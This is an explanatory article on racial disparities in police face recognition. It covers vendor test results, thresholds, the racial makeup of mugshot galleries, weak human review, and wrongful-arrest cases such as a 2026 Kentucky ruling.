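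The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 police custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer was in the gallery in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

With no threshold, Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. That result alone would not have revealed a problem. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who weren't in the gallery produced a false match 5.5% of the time for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so women accounted for nearly all of the gap between Black and white people at that threshold.

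The figure for white people is too small to give a precise ratio, because its standard error is as large as the figure itself. Still, the difference between white people and the other two groups was statistically significant.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the software then found only 87% of the Black people in the gallery, compared with 91% of the white people and 98% of the Asian people. A threshold of 0.85 was a reasonable compromise because the software found 97% of people overall, and the false match rate was 0.6% for Black people and zero for white people.

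Idemia's software did better. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale, it found everyone who was in the gallery and produced no false matches for any group. To compare the two products' errors, it helps to pick settings where they had similar false match rates overall:

| Searches with a false match | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
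| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Black women still had the highest rate with Idemia, but the differences were not statistically significant. At an even lower threshold of 2,010, the rates were 6.6% for Black people, 6.3% for Asian people and 3.5% for white people, and the differences between ethnic groups could also have been due to chance. The test does show that changing the software can remove most of a large gap, but with only 111 Black volunteers, it could easily have missed a modest one.

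In October 2025, the Police National Database did not yet use the better software. The laboratory wrote that the Home Office service "will" use Idemia's algorithm and gave no date for the change. SIA is right that nobody should judge today's best products by old results, but an innocent person's risk depends on the product the police have installed, which may be years behind the best ones.

Grother lists old algorithms as a separate risk and gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly.

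### Blurred and dark photos

The British volunteers sat for good photos, and NIST's 2019 study used no images from video surveillance. Critics have faulted NIST for testing on better photos than those in real use. NIST replies that good photos are enough to reveal the problem, because false match rates differ between groups even then. That fairly answers anyone who thinks the tests hide the gap altogether, but it doesn't settle how large the gap becomes when police search with a blurred still.

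Whether false matches still fall more often on Black people seems to depend on the software. NIST says poor photos may widen or narrow the gap in false matches, depending on the algorithm, and that the effect "remains to be fully characterized". There is firmer evidence that underexposure makes missed matches more common among people with dark skin.

Grother's 2026 talk does show that bad photos can cause false matches in general, instead of simply matching nobody. When a face was only 32 by 24 pixels, comparing it with a different person's face could produce a high score. False matches also increased as people turned their heads away from the camera.

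If blur raised every group's false match rate by the same factor, the ratio between groups would stay the same, but the group with the highest initial rate would have the most additional false matches. At the rates in SIA's example, a doubling would add one false match per 10,000 comparisons of white men and ten per 10,000 comparisons of Black women. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether blur does raise every group's rate by the same factor.

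### Searches without a threshold

Grother and colleagues called demographic differences in false matches "immaterial" when police use a fixed-length candidate list, because the system returns the same number of faces, such as 50, whoever is in the probe photo. SIA quotes this to defend the technology.

The arithmetic behind the point is simple. If *f* is the chance of a false match in one comparison, and the gallery holds *N* people, NIST gives the chance of at least one false match in a search as

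*1 − (1 − f)^N*

This assumes that the software compares the probe photo with each face separately, as most search algorithms do. With the rates in SIA's example and a gallery of 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the probe photo, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% for a white man, 22% for a Black man and 63% for a Black woman. With 100,000 people, it is over 99.9% for all three. The gap disappears because nearly every search produces a false match. Removing the threshold has the same effect, so the absence of a gap is a poor argument for the technology.

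A fixed-length list also doesn't put everyone in the gallery at equal risk of a false match. The National Physical Laboratory looked at who came first on Cognitec's list when the person in the probe photo wasn't in the gallery. With no threshold and equal numbers of searches for each group, the top candidate was a Black woman 20% of the time and a white man 13% of the time. With a threshold of 0.7, the figures were 37% and 4%, though the software then returned a candidate in only about a third of searches. Dropping the threshold therefore reduces the imbalance but doesn't quite remove it.

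The laboratory then adjusted its results to match the mix of people police arrest in England and Wales. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests, but they were 4% of the wrong top candidates with no threshold and 9% at a threshold of 0.7. Black men make up about 9% of arrests, and they were 10% of the wrong top candidates with no threshold and 16% at 0.7.

The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. But its gallery held equal numbers from each group, which a collection of real mugshots would not.

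## Mugshot databases, human review and wrongful arrests

The racial mix of a real mugshot gallery depends on whom the police have arrested. Garvie and colleagues illustrated this in 2016 with the case of Chris Wilson, a 26-year-old Black student at the University of South Florida. That February, Wilson and three others locked themselves together inside the gates of the Florida State Fair to protest against its treatment of Black students. Police arrested them for trespass, a misdemeanor, and took Wilson's fingerprints and mugshot. Wilson had never been arrested before and qualified for a diversion program. Wilson paid a fine and did community service, and prosecutors dropped the charge.

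Wilson's mugshot probably stayed on file. Nobody told Wilson that it had likely gone into two face recognition galleries, one run by the FBI and one by the Pinellas County sheriff, which more than 200 agencies searched thousands of times a year. It would remain there for life unless Wilson went to court to expunge the dropped charge. Every search of either gallery, whatever the crime, would compare Wilson's face with the probe photo, with a small risk of a false match each time.

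People in some databases can ask a court to remove their images, but the Daily Herald describes the process as typically arduous. Garvie and colleagues pointed to Michigan as a better model because its law required biometric data to be destroyed when a court cleared someone or the charges were dropped.

In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that forces were also holding some custody photos they should have deleted, Candelario (2026) reported in *Facial recognition technology*, written for the software vendor CaraComp. British police can search about 19 million custody photos, according to the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v5.5*.

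Arrest figures indicate how unbalanced a mugshot gallery can become. In Minnesota in 2014, Black people were 5.4% of the population and 24.5% of those arrested, while white people were 82.1% of the population and 57% of those arrested. Police arrested Black Minnesotans about six and a half times as often per head as white Minnesotans. In San Francisco, Black women made up 5.8% of the female population and 45.5% of female arrests in 2013. In more recent figures for England and Wales, which the National Physical Laboratory used in its 2025 tests, Black people made up about 10% of arrests and about 4% of the population.

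Arrest counts are only a rough guide to who is in a gallery, because someone arrested five times is counted five times. If police rearrest Black people more often, the figures overstate how many different Black people the gallery holds. Repeat arrests also increase a person's risk of being misidentified. Garvie told Eyal Press, for a 2023 New Yorker article summarized by Type Media Center, that the more often police pick you up, "the more tickets you've bought to the misidentification lottery". Each new mugshot adds a pose and expression that the software could confuse with a stranger's. An extra photo probably adds less risk than the first, since photos of the same person tend to get similar scores.

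### How the imbalance changes the risk

A hypothetical example can separate the effect of the gallery from that of the software. A state has 1 million Black and 4 million white adults, and its mugshot gallery holds 500,000 of each, which is half of the Black adults but only an eighth of the white adults. The software wrongly matches 2.5 in a million pairs of Black strangers and 1 in a million pairs of white strangers, and it never confuses people of different races.

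When police search for a Black suspect, the average Black adult's risk of a false match is

*0.5 × 2.5 in a million = 1.25 in a million*

When they search for a white suspect, the average white adult's risk is

*0.125 × 1 in a million = 0.125 in a million*

The Black adult's risk is ten times as high. A factor of 4 comes from the gallery and a factor of 2.5 from the software. Changing one thing at a time gives these results:

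| | Black adult's risk, per million | White adult's risk, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot search | 1.25 | 0.125 | 10 |
| Black error rate cut to the white rate | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 |
| Both error rates cut a hundredfold | 0.0125 | 0.00125 | 10 |
| Gallery of every adult's license photo | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The hundredfold gain in accuracy is worth having. Without it, a search for a Black suspect who isn't in the gallery produces 1.25 false matches on average, while with it, about one such search in 80 produces any. But the ratio between the two risks stays at ten, because both shrink by the same factor. NIST uses similar reasoning when it adjusts for the number of people from each group in its test gallery.

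All these figures are for a single search. Over a year, the risk also depends on how often police search for suspects of each race. If they search for equal numbers of Black and white suspects, the ratio stays at ten. If searches matched the population's racial makeup, with four white suspects for every Black one, the ratio would fall to 2.5. The San Diego figure that Garvie gave Congress suggests that they do not match it.

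The calculation doesn't work when a system always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, even if the suspect isn't in the gallery. In the hypothetical state, a search for an absent Black suspect would list 50 of the 1 million Black adults, and a search for an absent white suspect would list 50 of the 4 million white adults. The ratio between the two risks is again four, this time because fewer Black adults share the 50 places. Equal error rates or a hundredfold gain in accuracy would not change this ratio.

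In the last test that the FBI had published by 2016, its system included the right person among 50 candidates only 86% of the time, so one search in seven returned 50 innocent people. The test used a gallery one twenty-fifth the size of the one the FBI was using by 2016. A commentary in Scientific American calls for uniform minimum similarity scores, which would at least allow a search to return no candidates.

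### Mugshots or driver's licenses

People with an arrest record are probably more likely, on average, to have committed the crime. This is a good reason to search mugshots first, because fewer searches return only innocent people when the offender is in the database more often.

But an arrest record is very weak evidence that any one person committed a particular crime. Even if the offender is certain to be among the 500,000 Black people in the hypothetical gallery, the other 499,999 did not commit that crime. The argument is even weaker for someone like Wilson, whose only arrest was at a protest.

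The Daily Herald quotes Sakira Cook, counsel at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, as saying that a higher arrest rate "doesn't necessarily mean that African-Americans are committing crimes at higher rates". If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a past arrest is weaker evidence against a Black person than against a white person, but a face recognition search gives both mugshots the same weight.

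Police could also spread the risk more evenly by searching driver's license photos, but this would raise it for both groups. If every adult in the hypothetical state had a license, the ratio of Black to white risk would fall from ten to 2.5. The risk to white adults would rise eightfold, and the risk to Black adults would double because the half who weren't in the mugshot gallery would now be searched too. To make anyone safer, police would also have to raise the match threshold and accept more misses.

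Garvie and colleagues objected to license photo searches on the separate ground of privacy. The FBI had built its fingerprint and DNA databases mainly from arrests and investigations. By 2016 it could also request searches of license photos from 16 states. The Pinellas County system ran 8,000 searches a month on the faces of seven million Florida drivers, and officers could use it without reasonable suspicion.

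The same argument is going on in Britain, where police can search passport photos with the government's permission and have pushed to search driver's licenses too. A critic quoted in Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* objected that people had handed over those photos "because we wanted to drive on a road or leave the country".

Galleries of license photos can also be unbalanced. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, enrolled all of Honduras's driver's license photos to help combat a Central American gang. That put millions of Hondurans at risk of a false match in Arizona.

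In 2016, Garvie and her coauthors recommended that police have reasonable suspicion before searching mugshots, and that they search mugshots to identify someone from a video still or a secretly taken photo only when investigating a felony. Searches of driver's license photos would require a vote of the state legislature and, in most cases, a court order, and would be limited to serious crimes. Exceptions to the court order would include emergencies, missing children and identity fraud.

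Their proposal to purge mugshots after failed cases would help Wilson directly, but it might not change the racial ratio. If police in the invented state removed a fifth of each group from the gallery, each group's average risk would fall by a fifth and the ratio would still be ten. The ratio would fall only if a larger share of the Black entries came from failed cases, as might happen if police arrest Black people on weaker evidence.

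The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes letting police search either gallery. Guariglia (2025) makes the group's case in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, arguing that the technology is too dangerous for police to use, even if it is fully accurate.

### How well reviewers catch false matches

Whichever gallery police search, they rely on a person to reject false matches. In 2016, the evidence that this safeguard worked was poor. Garvie and colleagues cited a study in which people without special training made the wrong decision about a match half the time. As they reported it, that figure does not separate accepting the wrong person from rejecting the right one, so it doesn't mean that reviewers accuse half of the innocent people they see. They also found only eight systems where specialists reviewed the candidates.

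In the New Yorker, Press also describes what researchers call automation bias, a reluctance to question technology one doesn't understand. Press argues that officers who rely heavily on the software ignore evidence that may plainly contradict it.

British figures suggest that reviewers probably reject most of the possible matches that face recognition software returns. UK police ran 291,341 searches on existing images in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to Candelario's account of the inspectorate's findings. In Scotland, only 81 of 4,006 searches, about 2%, produced a positive match or a lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the Scottish one includes searches in child abuse investigations and counts results that proved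 useful, but the gap between them is very wide.

Even good human review lets some errors through when police run this many searches. About 216,000 of the UK searches returned a possible match. If reviewers wrongly accepted a candidate in one of every 1,000 of these searches, police would suspect the wrong person about 216 times a year.

The inspectors found that officers in some cases "placed excessive reliance on potential matches" and did too few checks. The software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Police did not always record its use, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Missing records also make it impossible to count how often reviewers make mistakes. Earlier that month, the Home Office had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

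Garvie (2023) argued that in the United States a face recognition match is often a lead "only on paper" and that in many cases it has been the main or only evidence of identity. One of her examples was the wrongful arrest of Nijeer Parks. The detective, who had not witnessed the crime, followed up the match only by comparing the suspect's photo with Parks's mugshot by eye. That is a weak check on the software because it adds no new evidence, whereas checking where Parks had been at the time would have added some.

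In January 2020, Detroit police took Robert Williams from his home in front of his family and held him overnight, as Jones (2026) recounts in *The Face of Criminality*. They then showed him two images from a boutique's security footage, and he said, "No, this is not me." An officer could have compared those images with Williams's face before taking him away.

### The Kentucky ruling

A case from Florence, Kentucky, involved both an old mugshot and a careless review. On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank there, using what appeared to be a fake Texas driver's license. The teller refused and the man left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through face recognition software.

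*Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. Osorio's later lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose him. It alleges that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match, despite obvious differences in haircut, head shape and facial features between men who shared little beyond being Black and having facial hair.

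Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank, and he sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

On November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. For now, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law.

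Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling doesn't establish what happened, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. One trial court's decision also doesn't bind others, and this one doesn't settle what counts as corroboration. If it is enough for a detective to compare the two photos, as in the Parks case, police can satisfy the rule without learning anything new.

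Written policy did not prevent the arrest. According to the complaint, Florence's police department allowed officers to use face recognition only for leads. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, investigators are likewise supposed to establish through other evidence that the person found is the perpetrator.

The warrant requirement didn't prevent it either. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant is one more human reviewer, but can't question a match without knowing how the police got it. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

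### Counting wrongful arrests

Counts of wrongful arrests involving face recognition published in 2026 differ. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen in recent years. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since CBS counted arrests "linked to" the technology, which could include cases where police also had other evidence. Most, but not all, of the people in the federation's count were Black.

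The Florida man was Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says an algorithm wrongly flagged him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, across the state. Like Osorio, he was suspected of a crime far from home.

Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that another lawsuit, against police in Reno, Nevada, concerns their reliance on private security systems. Cleaning up mugshot galleries would not prevent false matches from a private company's database.

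None of these counts can yield an error rate. Cases tend to come to light when someone sues or a reporter finds them, and many defendants never learn that police used face recognition. The public defender in Pinellas County said in 2016 that prosecutors had not given his office any information about face recognition in almost 15 years, although the sheriff's system was possibly the most heavily used in the country. The counts also leave out innocent people who plead guilty to minor charges without knowing about the search.

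The number of arrests that followed a match is also missing, so the rate of mistakes can't be calculated. A dozen mistakes would be 0.012% of 100,000 arrests but 12% of 100.

The racial breakdown has the same weakness. Suppose two-thirds of the wrongly arrested are Black. If two-thirds of all people arrested after a match are Black, then the error rate per arrest is the same for Black people as for everyone else. If only a third are Black, their error rate is four times that of everyone else. Even then, the list would not show whether the software, the gallery or the reviewer caused the disparity.

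Garvie and colleagues proposed in 2016 that every agency publish its yearly number of searches, the crimes involved, the databases searched, and the arrests and convictions that followed. These figures would supply the denominator for an error rate, but finding the errors would still require audits. Only nine of the 52 agencies in their survey said they checked their officers' searches for misuse, and only one of those, the Michigan State Police, could prove that it did.
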